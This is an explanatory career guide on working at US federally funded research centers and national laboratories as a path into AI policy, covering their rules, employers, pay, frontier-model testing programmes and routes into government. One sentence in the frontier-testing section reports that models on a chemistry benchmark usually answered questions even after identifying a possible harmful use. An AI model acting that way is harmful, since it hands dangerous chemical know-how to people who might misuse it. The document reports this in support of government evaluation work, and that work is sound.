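# Working at US federally funded research centers and national laboratories as a route into AI policy

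## What FFRDCs and national laboratories are

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are research institutions that US government agencies fund and direct but that universities, nonprofits or companies run. The best known are the Department of Energy's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Other FFRDCs study defense policy, design air traffic systems or operate telescopes. FFRDCs offer a possible way into AI policy without joining the civil service. Their staff do research for the agencies that make policy, sometimes with information that outsiders never see, but usually work for the organization that runs the center rather than for the federal government.

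The model comes from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as parts of the atomic bomb project. According to Gallo's (2026) Congressional Research Service report, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, people widely believed then, and still believe, that government rules are too rigid to recruit and keep technical talent. The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969, according to *FFRDCs*, a primer from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs six of the centers.

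As of February 2026, 12 federal agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 FFRDCs. The Department of Energy sponsored 16 and the Department of Defense 10. In fiscal 2024, the 41 centers did over $31 billion of federally funded research and development. That was 17% of the federally funded total, up from 5% in 1953.

### The exchange between a center and its sponsor

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, defines federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC exists to fill a special, long-term need for research or development that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could fill as effectively. It also gets more access to government and supplier data, government employees and government facilities than a normal contract would allow.

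The need for supplier data helps explain most of an FFRDC's obligations. Suppose the Air Force wants to know whether a company's proposed satellite will work. A rival manufacturer may have the right engineers, but no company wants to show its designs to a rival, and the Air Force would have good reason to distrust the rival's verdict. The Air Force needs an evaluator that can see all the relevant data and has nothing to sell.

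To establish a center, the agency that wants it, which the regulation calls the sponsor, must first check that existing sources cannot meet the need effectively. It must normally publish a notice at least 90 days ahead and invite comments. It also needs enough expertise to judge the center's work, and it must define the center's mission clearly enough to separate the center's tasks from those that belong with ordinary companies. The head of the agency must approve the new center.

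The sponsor and the center then sign a sponsoring agreement, which can run for up to five years. The center gets its special access. In return it must

- work in the public interest, with objectivity and independence;
- stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage;
- disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor;
- not use its access to compete with private companies.

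A center may take work from other agencies if its sponsor allows it and the private sector cannot do the same work. An energy laboratory can therefore do a project for a different department.

The sponsor must review the agreement before it expires. Officials consider whether the need still exists, whether someone else could now meet it, and whether the center has been effective, independent and reasonably economical. The agency head can then renew the agreement for up to five more years. If the sponsor no longer needs the center, another agency can take it over. If none does, the government phases the center out.

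Many of these relationships are very old, despite the five-year terms. Gallo notes that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964, and that RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization, has run Project Air Force since 1946. But operators sometimes lose a center. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that works mainly on national security, replaced RAND at the Science and Technology Policy Institute in 2003. In 2018 the Department of Energy brought in a new contractor at Los Alamos after health and safety problems under the old one. A person who takes a job at a center works for the contractor, and the center can later move to a different one.

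MITRE treats the ban on competing as the sharpest difference between FFRDCs and commercial contractors. An FFRDC generally cannot bid against companies for federal work, though it can bid for the right to run an FFRDC. The Department of Defense (which now also uses the name Department of War) is stricter than the general regulation and lets only nonprofits run its centers. However, the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) allows three research laboratories, IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to respond to solicitations for programs that promote research or technology transfer.

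These rules exist in two versions, though the difference hardly matters to someone choosing a job. The government is rewriting the whole regulation in plainer language, and the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the same exchange under new section numbers (35.401 to 35.409). Defense contracting officers have used it since February 1, 2026. According to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), virtually all agencies have adopted the interim rewrite, and the council in charge formally proposed this part on September 18, 2026, without giving a date for a final rule.

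### Why the staff are not civil servants

Federal rules govern how an agency recruits its own scientists and what it can pay them. When an agency contracts with MITRE or the University of California for research, the contractor does the hiring. Gallo writes that many federal restrictions, including those on pay and hiring, then do not apply. Some critics complain, however, that the Department of Energy now supervises its laboratories so closely that they have lost much of their original flexibility. Congress also limits how many staff-years of technical work the Department of Defense can buy from its centers, so those centers cannot simply grow to meet demand.

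Employers can add their own conditions. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *What Are FFRDCs?* describes the institute as a private, nonprofit corporation, yet every employee must be a US citizen and get and keep a security clearance.

Being outside government also limits what FFRDC staff may do. Under a 2011 letter that MITRE cites from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office that oversees purchasing rules, only government employees may do "inherently governmental" work. FFRDC staff may do work "closely associated" with it, such as analyzing an agency's budget, studying the feasibility of a new regulation, drafting policy documents, and evaluating the technical side of companies' bids. An FFRDC analyst can therefore write a paper laying out an agency's options, but a government official has to choose among them.

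Some federal employees do work on the same sites. Each Department of Energy FFRDC has a field office next to it, where civil servants from the department supervise the contractor. The laboratory's own staff work for the contractor, which may be a company that exists to run the laboratory.

### The three official types

The Department of Defense sorts FFRDCs into three types, and the National Science Foundation uses the same types for FFRDCs across the government. Research and development laboratories invent and prototype technology and pass some of it to industry. Study and analysis centers give agencies independent advice on policy, strategy and decisions. Systems engineering and integration centers help agencies specify, choose and test complicated systems, and check that the parts work together.

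The spending figures below are sums of the amounts that Gallo lists for each center.

| Official type | Centers | Federally funded R&D, fiscal 2024 | Where RAND, IDA, MITRE and the energy laboratories fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratories | 26 | about $27.1 billion | The 16 energy laboratories that are FFRDCs; IDA's Center for Communications and Computing; MITRE's Center for Advanced Aviation System Development |
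| Study and analysis centers | 10 | about $0.9 billion | RAND's Arroyo Center, National Defense Research Institute, Project Air Force and Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center; IDA's Systems and Analyses Center and Science and Technology Policy Institute; MITRE's CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare |
| Systems engineering and integration centers | 5 | about $3.3 billion | MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, Center for Enterprise Modernization and National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence |

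All four of RAND's centers do studies and analysis. IDA has two study centers and one laboratory. MITRE runs centers of all three types, including four of the five systems engineering centers. One of those four, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, serves the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards.

Policy analysis is a small part of the FFRDC system. Study and analysis centers account for less than 3% of the spending. RAND's four centers together did $234.6 million of federally funded work in fiscal 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories alone did nearly twenty times as much. The gap in jobs is probably smaller than the gap in spending, because laboratories also have to pay for expensive equipment. Still, most FFRDC work is science and engineering, and the 16 energy laboratories account for about two thirds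 of all spending.

A center's official type describes the center as a whole and is a weak guide to any particular job there. A large laboratory can employ policy analysts, for example, and a study center can employ engineers.

### Hard cases

The quickest way to check whether an organization is an FFRDC is to look it up in the official register, the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), kept by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). According to the list's general notes, NCSES adds a center when the head of the sponsoring agency notifies it in writing that he or she has approved the center. NCSES does not decide which organizations qualify. An organization can closely resemble an FFRDC but not be one because no agency head has approved it.

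The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and 16 of them are FFRDCs. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which does similar kinds of research but is an ordinary federal laboratory because the department runs it without an outside operator. A scientist whom the department hires there is a civil servant, under federal hiring and pay rules. The Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research is also an FFRDC, but it is not one of the 17 because its sponsor is the Department of Health and Human Services.

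The **Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL)** was once an FFRDC and later became a university-affiliated research center (UARC). All 15 UARCs have sponsors in the Department of Defense. Like FFRDCs, they have long-term relationships with their sponsors, access to sensitive information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. According to Gallo, the main differences are that a UARC must belong to a university, must have education as part of its mission, and has more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. Defense oversight of UARCs is also looser. A Defense FFRDC's primary sponsor must approve all of its work before it goes on contract, while the military service or agency that sponsors a UARC handles policy and contract oversight itself.

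Some university-run laboratories are FFRDCs rather than UARCs, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Caltech's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Stanford's SLAC accelerator laboratory. Working at APL, a UARC, may feel much like working at Lincoln Laboratory, and neither job is federal employment.

**An ordinary think tank** may study the same questions as RAND's Project Air Force, employ similar people and even win a government contract to do it. But no sponsoring agency has committed to maintaining it as a long-term resource, and a contract gives it only the access the job requires. It can also choose its own topics, take money from whoever it likes and campaign for its conclusions, all of which are hard to reconcile with an FFRDC's duties to its sponsor. People who mainly want to argue in public for a policy would be better suited to a think tank.

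Ordinary contractors, such as consulting and engineering firms, also put private employees to work on government problems, often in the same offices as FFRDC staff. But these firms compete for their contracts, can sell products to the government and normally see only the data they need for the task. The boundary is less firm than it looks, because FFRDCs are supposed to do what companies cannot do *as effectively*, and companies have improved a great deal since the 1940s. The contractors' trade association argues that companies can now do much of the systems engineering work that goes to FFRDCs, but concedes that the research laboratories have facilities that for-profit contractors do not.

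FFRDC status belongs to a center, and the organization that runs the center may do other work. The regulation requires the center to be either an autonomous organization or an identifiable separate unit of its parent. The ban on competing applies only to the center. For example, Sandia's operator is a subsidiary of Honeywell, a large industrial company that can seek federal contracts through its other businesses.

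The same issue arises for job seekers at RAND, where donors pay for some of the AI work and the FFRDCs do other work for their government sponsors. Only some RAND researchers work under a sponsoring agreement, with the access and restrictions that come with it. The employer's name in a job advertisement doesn't show whether the job is under such an agreement, so an applicant has to ask which unit the job is in and who pays for the work.

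## What AI policy and technical governance staff do there

AI policy and technical governance staff at these institutions do three kinds of work. Policy analysts study the government's options for dealing with a problem and the likely effects of each. Technical advisers explain a technology and its risks to an agency that must make decisions about it. Researchers and engineers build AI systems, attack them and measure what they can do. Many jobs mix these, but the main kind of work usually determines which degree an employer wants and whether a new hire mostly writes memos or code.

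### Policy analysis for the White House

The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) is IDA's FFRDC for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. About half of its projects are for that office, the STPI researcher Walter Valdivia says in *Walter Valdivia Researches for the White House*, a Biden-era interview in Issues in Science and Technology. The rest are for agencies such as the Department of Energy, NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

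A project starts with an official's question. In an urgent case, the White House office might phone and ask for a memo within 48 hours, perhaps on research spending or the known effects of a policy. (Valdivia had been at STPI for only six months and had not yet had an urgent request.) A longer project might support a report by a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies. The project leader assembles a team of junior and senior researchers, who design the study, collect data (sometimes by calling several universities), analyze it and write up the results. The team also meets with the official who is the project's main contact.

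Valdivia, who had previously worked at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the huge advantage of an FFRDC was having a reader. STPI's staff answer questions that someone in government has already asked, while think tank staff hope that someone in government will read their papers. STPI's answer may still be that an official's favored policy is a bad idea.

None of Valdivia's examples was about AI. IDA's *Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) Fellowship* lists space, national security, health and emerging technology among the institute's usual subjects, but not AI. Sponsors' needs determine the topics, so someone who joins STPI to work on AI could spend much of their time on other subjects.

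The fellowship, STPI's entry route for recent graduates, is a paid, full-time job for a fixed term. Fellows review literature, analyze data, write memos and present findings to sponsors. Applicants need no policy experience, and people with PhDs cannot apply. IDA evaluates applications in February, brings finalists to Washington for a day of interviews and a group project, and usually starts fellows in mid-July. The posted rules require a bachelor's degree earned between May 2023 and July 2025, with slightly earlier dates for people who have or are studying for a master's. Those dates fit a class starting in 2025, so later applicants will need to check for new ones.

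Elsewhere at IDA, most researchers start in one of two jobs, according to IDA's *Research Structure*. Research associates typically have a recent bachelor's or master's degree and work under more experienced colleagues. Research analysts need a doctorate, a master's degree with eight years of experience, or a bachelor's degree with ten.

### Government money and donors' money at RAND

RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $469.7 million, according to its *How We're Funded*. Federal agencies supplied about 71% of it, and contributions and foundations about 19%. Only part of the federal share is FFRDC money. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies paid RAND $72.6 million, but that department sponsors none of RAND's four FFRDCs.

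Much of RAND's AI work happens at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), which is not an FFRDC. RAND says much of the center's research is independently initiated and supported by donors. RAND as a whole uses philanthropic money for questions that may be too big, complex or new for its clients. Its published list of large donors includes Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, and a charitable fund that gave on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, another major funder in that field. The list does not show which gifts paid for CAST.

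CAST had more than 75 people when it advertised for an AI policy research resident in mid-2026. According to RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist*, CAST's teams work on ways to verify international AI agreements, on secure data centers, on energy for AI, and on evaluating the biological risks of AI. CAST also runs Canary, a joint project on risk evaluation and biosecurity with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

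A CAST resident's project can begin without a request from an agency. The resident helps identify a policy question and scope the project, then designs the research, reads the literature and interviews experts. The result may be a policy brief, a memo or part of a longer report, which the resident presents to senior policy audiences. Some assignments require a rapid response, and the posting also mentions client work, so residents don't choose all their own questions.

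The source of the money affects several parts of the job:

- **Who sets the question.** An FFRDC study needs a sponsor who wants it. CAST can study something that no agency has asked about, as long as donors will pay.
- **Who reads the answer.** An FFRDC report has a government reader from the start, but if it is classified, few other people can see it. CAST can write for a wider audience, but may have to find its own readers in government.
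- **Who can be hired.** CAST prefers people who can get a security clearance, which requires US citizenship, but does not insist on it. Non-citizens can therefore apply, although the posting does not mention visas. They generally cannot do classified FFRDC work.
- **How long the job lasts.** The CAST appointment is for three years, with possible renewal and some options for longer employment. An FFRDC job can also be temporary, as the STPI fellowship is.

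### Technical advice at Oak Ridge and MITRE

In January 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory advertised a junior advisory job under the title *Associate Emerging Technology Analyst*. According to the posting, the analyst takes a topic such as AI or advanced materials, consults specialists at the laboratory and partner agencies, and writes a report of one to three pages. The reports go to the laboratory's leaders and outside sponsors, who may also want slides or a briefing. Some reports are classified, and the laboratory teaches new analysts the basics of intelligence analysis. It accepts degrees in political science, international affairs and languages as well as in science and engineering, so the job is a way into a national laboratory for people who cannot write software.

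MITRE's advice tends to be more technical. MITRE's *Discovery, Innovation, and Solutions* (2025) describes the work of MITRE Labs, which runs 15 "innovation centers", including one for AI and autonomy. One of its projects is AI assurance, which means establishing that an AI system is reliable and secure enough for its job. Staff develop standards and best practices for AI assurance, and identify new threats with ATLAS, a knowledge base of tactics for attacking AI systems. ATLAS draws on real attacks and demonstrations by security teams, so engineers defending an AI system can look up what attackers have done elsewhere.

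MITRE does not name a government sponsor for either project in that overview. It says that MITRE Labs draws on its experience running FFRDCs and that MITRE also works through public-private partnerships. An applicant therefore has to ask who funds a particular job, as at RAND.

### Building and testing AI at the energy laboratories

Three of the energy laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are responsible for the science and engineering of US nuclear weapons. Most of the others, including Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, are mainly civilian science laboratories. The weapons laboratories tend to do more classified work for military and intelligence users, and the science laboratories more research that staff can publish. There are exceptions, such as the Oak Ridge analyst, who needs a high-level clearance, and a short research internship at Livermore, which requires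 none.

The Trustworthy and Reliable AI Laboratory at **Los Alamos**, part of a cyber research group, advertised for an early-career engineer in July 2026. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Research Engineer (Scientist 1/2)*, the engineer works with users, including the Department of Energy, the Department of War, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, to identify an unmet need. The engineer then builds a prototype, tests it in realistic conditions and helps turn it into software the users can rely on. Typical projects involve AI agents or language models that look up documents before they answer.

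The job involves less governance than the group's name suggests. The posting includes evaluation, but most of the duties involve building AI tools for national security agencies. It does not mention judging whether a company's new model is safe to release. Making AI reliable for a government user is useful experience for technical governance, but someone who wants to test frontier models should ask how much of that work the group does.

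**Oak Ridge's** Center for AI Security Research is closer to technical governance. Its director, Edmon Begoli, told GovCIO Media & Research (*DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*) that people can take months to assess an AI system that an agency wants to deploy within a month. The center aims to speed this up with software that does part of the assessment on powerful computers. One tool, Lantern, lets researchers quickly examine how attacks affect AI systems. When Begoli spoke, the center was preparing another, Photon, to evaluate large numbers of models. The center works with the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to spread the tools across government.

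**Livermore**, a weapons laboratory, employs policy researchers at its Center for Global Security Research. *Graduate Research Associate, Center for Global Security Research (Fall 2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website, describes an internship there for graduate students and recent graduates. Associates do an independent project on a subject such as arms control, cybersecurity or biosecurity, help run workshops, present their findings to laboratory staff and write a report or publication. The listed subjects don't include AI, though it bears on several of them. The listing's text is AI-generated, so its details are worth checking with the laboratory.

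### Pay and conditions

The postings that give salaries suggest that a policy job at RAND can pay about as much as an engineering job at Los Alamos. The comparison is rough, because RAND asks for more experience and living costs differ.

| Job | Pay | Minimum education and experience | Appointment and location | Citizenship and clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND CAST policy resident, associate level | $110,900–$152,500 | PhD, or master's and 3 years, or bachelor's and 5 years | Three years, renewable; remote work possible | Preferred |
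| RAND CAST policy resident, specialist level | $126,400–$183,300 | PhD and 3 years, or master's and 6 years, or bachelor's and 8 years | Same | Preferred |
| STPI fellow | Paid; amount not posted | Recent bachelor's; no PhDs | Fixed term; Washington | IDA requires both of all employees |
| Los Alamos research engineer, Scientist 1 | $96,600–$158,000 | STEM bachelor's and 2 years, or equivalent | Regular appointment; onsite | Both, with rare exceptions on citizenship |
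| Los Alamos research engineer, Scientist 2 | $106,400–$176,000 | STEM bachelor's and 4 years | Same | Same |
| Oak Ridge technology analyst | Not posted | Bachelor's in a wide range of fields | Not posted | Both |
| Livermore graduate associate | $6,752–$8,201 a month | Graduate student or recent graduate | Fall internship; Livermore, California | No clearance for up to 179 days; limits on some nationalities |

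Los Alamos encourages people with the right degree but less than two years of experience to apply. A new engineer normally has to stay in the job for a year before applying for another post at the laboratory.

### The Genesis Mission is mostly AI for science

Much of the current excitement about AI at the energy laboratories comes from the Genesis Mission, which has little to do with governance. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a plan to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and datasets in one AI platform that can help automate experiments. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, says the goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade. The founding order asks for at least 20 challenges, which according to Converge Digest all come from scientific and technical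 fields, not AI governance.

The Genesis Mission's first-year cohort reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported $159 million in new project awards, $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. Genesis's chief, Darío Gil, disputes reports that the department is diverting other research money to the program. Chemists and physicists who want to use AI may find good jobs here, but the laboratories' AI budgets don't indicate how many AI governance jobs they have.

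Genesis and similar programs create some security problems for governance staff to work on. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the government is pushing laboratories central to the nuclear deterrent to work closely with AI companies. That could help defense research, but it also makes any theft of intellectual property more damaging.

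### The laboratories' part in testing frontier models

Testing whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing which of its answers are right. Much of that knowledge is classified, and the energy laboratories have it. The Department of Energy (2024) therefore planned, in a memorandum with the Commerce Department, to lead classified and unclassified evaluations of AI models for nuclear and radiological threats. It also planned to evaluate models for chemical and biological threats, before and after companies release them, and to help Commerce work with the laboratories and use their computers.

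The laboratories also joined TRAINS, a government taskforce on testing AI for national security risks. Its members at launch in November 2024 included the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Tech Jack Solutions reported that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026 and still included the Department of Energy. Membership is weaker evidence than a published test, and the memorandum records what the department intended under the previous administration. Neither the membership nor the memorandum shows how many laboratory staff now test frontier models.

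The taskforce belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing unit at NIST. By October 2026 the government had renamed the center, which NIST's current page calls the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and coordinates with the Department of Energy and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to OrangeSlices' copy of the announcement.

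CAISI sometimes gets specialist help from a company instead of a laboratory. For its first benchmark with the company Scale AI, the government chose chemistry, and Scale produced 600 questions and tested about 30 models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were generally about 50% accurate. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. People who want to build such tests for the government can therefore also work at a company.

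A newer testing program gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not name the Department of Energy or its laboratories, though it lets the lead agencies coordinate with others.

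The administration finalized the framework in early August 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that it is voluntary and covers hacking capabilities. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The energy laboratories may have some part in it, but the public evidence for their role is mainly in nuclear, chemical and biological testing.

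FFRDCs could get a larger role. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Under the order, other agencies help design the tests, but nobody outside government checks the results. The federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint FFRDCs as independent assessors, and suggests centers run by MITRE, IDA, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts.

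### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also proposes a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department, to address a staffing problem. Commerce has to evaluate AI models, develop standards and advise on export controls, but federal hiring is slow and pay is limited. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. An FFRDC could hire more flexibly, and researchers might accept less than industry pay in return for the freedom to publish and work on important problems.

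The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, run regular evaluations, look for security flaws and respond quickly to new developments. The federation outlines two options, a prototype and a full version. The prototype would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full version would be comparable to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

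Before founding a new center, Commerce would have to show that existing ones cannot do this work, and the federation argues that they cannot. It says that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense, that MITRE's cybersecurity center for NIST does not do general model evaluation, and that the AI work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley is largely for scientific discovery. This is a reasonable account of what those centers do now, but it does not rule out giving one of them a new task, which the federation's own plan for independent assessors would do.

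It is also unclear how much the new laboratory would narrow the pay gap. The Los Alamos job pays at most $176,000 even at the higher level, so FFRDC status alone does not bring industry salaries. To pay more, the laboratory would need steady funding from Congress. Setting it up would also take time. MITRE won the contract for Commerce's existing FFRDC about 17 months after the department's first public notice.

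## How well these jobs lead to government, and what they cost

The case for taking one of these jobs as a step toward government rests on four claims: staff learn how an agency works, meet the officials who use their research, gain a credential that neither political party objects to, and can do technical work for the government without becoming civil servants. Each claim is true of only some of these jobs, and even a job with all four advantages may not lead to an offer from an agency.

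### Learning how an agency works

The first two claims are most convincing for the study centers. According to IDA, fellows at the Science and Technology Policy Institute frequently meet sponsors at team meetings and presentations, and may attend high-level meetings where they can talk with policymakers. Someone who spends a year or two in those meetings learns things that are hard to learn from outside: which office handles what, how officials like their questions answered, and which ideas they have already rejected.

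*The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends choosing jobs early in a policy career by the people you would meet, what you would learn, the skills you would build and the strength of the credential, even if the job has little to do with AI. By that standard, a fellow who spends a year on space policy hasn't wasted it. But the guide adds that people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years should probably get into AI work sooner.

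Laboratory jobs vary more. An engineer who builds software for an intelligence agency meets the software's users, who may have no say over AI policy. A chemist on a Genesis Mission project may deal mainly with research managers at the Department of Energy. Contacts also tend to be with one sponsor, so they help most with a move there. An applicant can ask at the interview which officials the last person in the job met, and how often.

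### A credential that suits career jobs

FFRDC staff have to be objective, and their employers cannot campaign for a party's program, so the work does little to associate them with a party. That is useful because people who become closely associated with one party can lose career options when the other takes power, as 80,000 Hours warns.

Experience at these centers and labs is less useful for getting political appointments. New administrations often fill those positions from think tanks that share their ideology, and a neutral record does little to show loyalty. However, the executive branch has only about 4,000 political appointments. Most agency staff are career civil servants, and a nonpartisan technical record suits those jobs well.

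Experience in Congress may be a stronger credential in Washington than research experience. 80,000 Hours judges that three years as a congressional staffer often signals deeper policy knowledge than three years at a think tank. This is a career adviser's opinion, and it doesn't address FFRDCs directly.

### Technical work outside the civil service

America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) lists burdensome hiring and uncompetitive pay among the barriers that keep AI talent out of federal jobs. Applicants to agencies often wait months for a reply. FFRDCs can avoid some of these problems because the contractors that run them do the hiring.

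These jobs don't come with the authority to make policy. IDA tells applicants that staff at its policy institute are "not directly involved in making policy". People who are happy for others to use their work may never need to leave, but anyone who wants to write rules or choose which models an agency tests will have to join the government at some point.

### Three ways across

The simplest way into government is to apply for a federal job. FFRDC staff compete on the same terms as everyone else, though they may hear about a vacancy early and the hiring manager may already know their work.

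Federal hiring has been unstable. The government workforce fell 9.9%, from 2.31 million employees in September 2024 to 2.08 million in January 2026, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found in government data that the number of federal physical scientists fell 12% from 2024 to 2025, compared with 8% over the previous 26 years. Agencies have since resumed some hiring, including after the deferred resignation program, which paid staff to leave (Federal News Network, *Thousands of feds who took the DRP have essentially been replaced*, 2026). But the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has lost more staff than it had recently gained, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026). Agencies that have lost experts may want to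 hire but may lack the budget or permission to do so.

The second way is a temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The law lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government, an FFRDC or certain other nonprofits. It works as follows:

1. The agency and the center agree on the job, its length and how they will split the cost. The employee has to consent, and must normally have held a career position at the center for at least 90 days.
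2. The employee either joins the agency temporarily or stays on the center's payroll while working there. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies, so someone on loan from MITRE, for example, generally can't help decide whether MITRE gets a contract.
3. The assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. The employee then normally goes back to the center.

The chance to go on temporary assignment to an agency is probably the best feature of the FFRDC route for someone who is unsure about government. The employee can work inside the agency and still have a job to return to. But an assignment doesn't automatically become a permanent federal job, and the center has to be willing to spare a good researcher for a year or two. Applicants should ask whether anyone on the team has done one.

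The third way is to follow a senior colleague. 80,000 Hours says junior think tank researchers sometimes get entry-level political jobs when their boss joins a new administration. The same could happen at an FFRDC, which is a reason to prefer a manager who has served in government. But it is hard to plan around, because it depends on an election, on the boss getting a job, and on the boss wanting to bring the researcher along.

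### How many people make the move

RAND's *AI policy research resident*, a job advertisement for a center that works on AI and security, lists where former staff have gone. The government destinations include the National Security Council, the Department of Defense, Congress, the US AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI) and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports of AI chips. The companies include Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

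This is good evidence that the move is possible, but it doesn't show how common the move is, because RAND does not give the number of people who went to each place or the total number who left. Some may also have worked in government before they joined RAND, in which case their time at RAND was not the only thing that helped them return.

IDA says its policy fellows have gone on to graduate study in evaluation, law, and science and technology studies, and to careers in nonprofits, management consulting and science writing. It does not mention government jobs. Some fellows may well have taken them, but IDA would presumably have said so if it wanted to advertise a route into government.

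The Horizon Fellowship places technology experts in agencies, Congress and think tanks. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* reports that 100% of alumni went on to full-time policy and public service jobs or graduate programs. That figure includes alumni who join think tanks or start degrees at RAND's graduate school, so the share who stayed in the federal government could be much lower. Horizon also selects its fellows, many of whom might have found policy jobs without the fellowship.

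Applicants can get better numbers by asking a team leader, who should know how many people left the team in the last three years and how many of them went to a federal agency. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad*, a newsletter on technology policy careers, recommends talking to people who hold the jobs you want to have in two or three years. If none of them came through an FFRDC, that is a bad sign for the route, at least into those people's agency.

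### Where career guides put FFRDCs

80,000 Hours sorts the places to work on US AI policy into five groups: the White House, federal departments and agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy organizations. It has no separate group for FFRDCs, and it lists RAND among think tanks in both *AI policy and strategy research* and *Think tank research*. By contrast, *Working in Quasi-Governmental Research*, a chapter in a careers book for quantitative social scientists, treats FFRDCs, national laboratories and university-affiliated centers as a category separate from government and consulting.

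80,000 Hours considers distance from decision makers the biggest drawback of think tanks. That criticism fits RAND CAST fairly well, since donors pay for much of its work and officials don't have to read it. It fits FFRDC studies less well because agencies commission them.

80,000 Hours also suggests judging an institution by its formal power, which is legal authority such as control of a budget or export rules, and its informal power, which is influence over people with that authority. FFRDCs have no formal power over AI policy, but a center with a sponsor that listens to it can have a lot of informal power. FFRDCs deserve more attention than their absence from the list implies, though mainly as places to learn and advise.

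### What staff give up

Sponsors choose most of the research questions, so an analyst who thinks the government is ignoring the most important risk from AI may spend the year on something else. Staff can still do some research of their own choosing. Through its Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, the Department of Energy lets its laboratories spend a small part of their budgets on research that staff propose. Staff compete for this money, and a proposal for technical research is likely to fit the program better than one for a paper on AI law. IDA encourages its fellows to do independent policy research related to their tasks and publish it in journals or at conferences.

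A sponsor can also restrict publication, even of unclassified work. This hurts job seekers because many policy employers ask for a writing sample. Horizon Institute for Public Service calls policy memos the nearest thing to a universal currency in the field, but an FFRDC analyst may have written many good memos and not be allowed to share any. It makes sense to ask in advance what the team has published lately, and to make sure that at least one project a year can be public.

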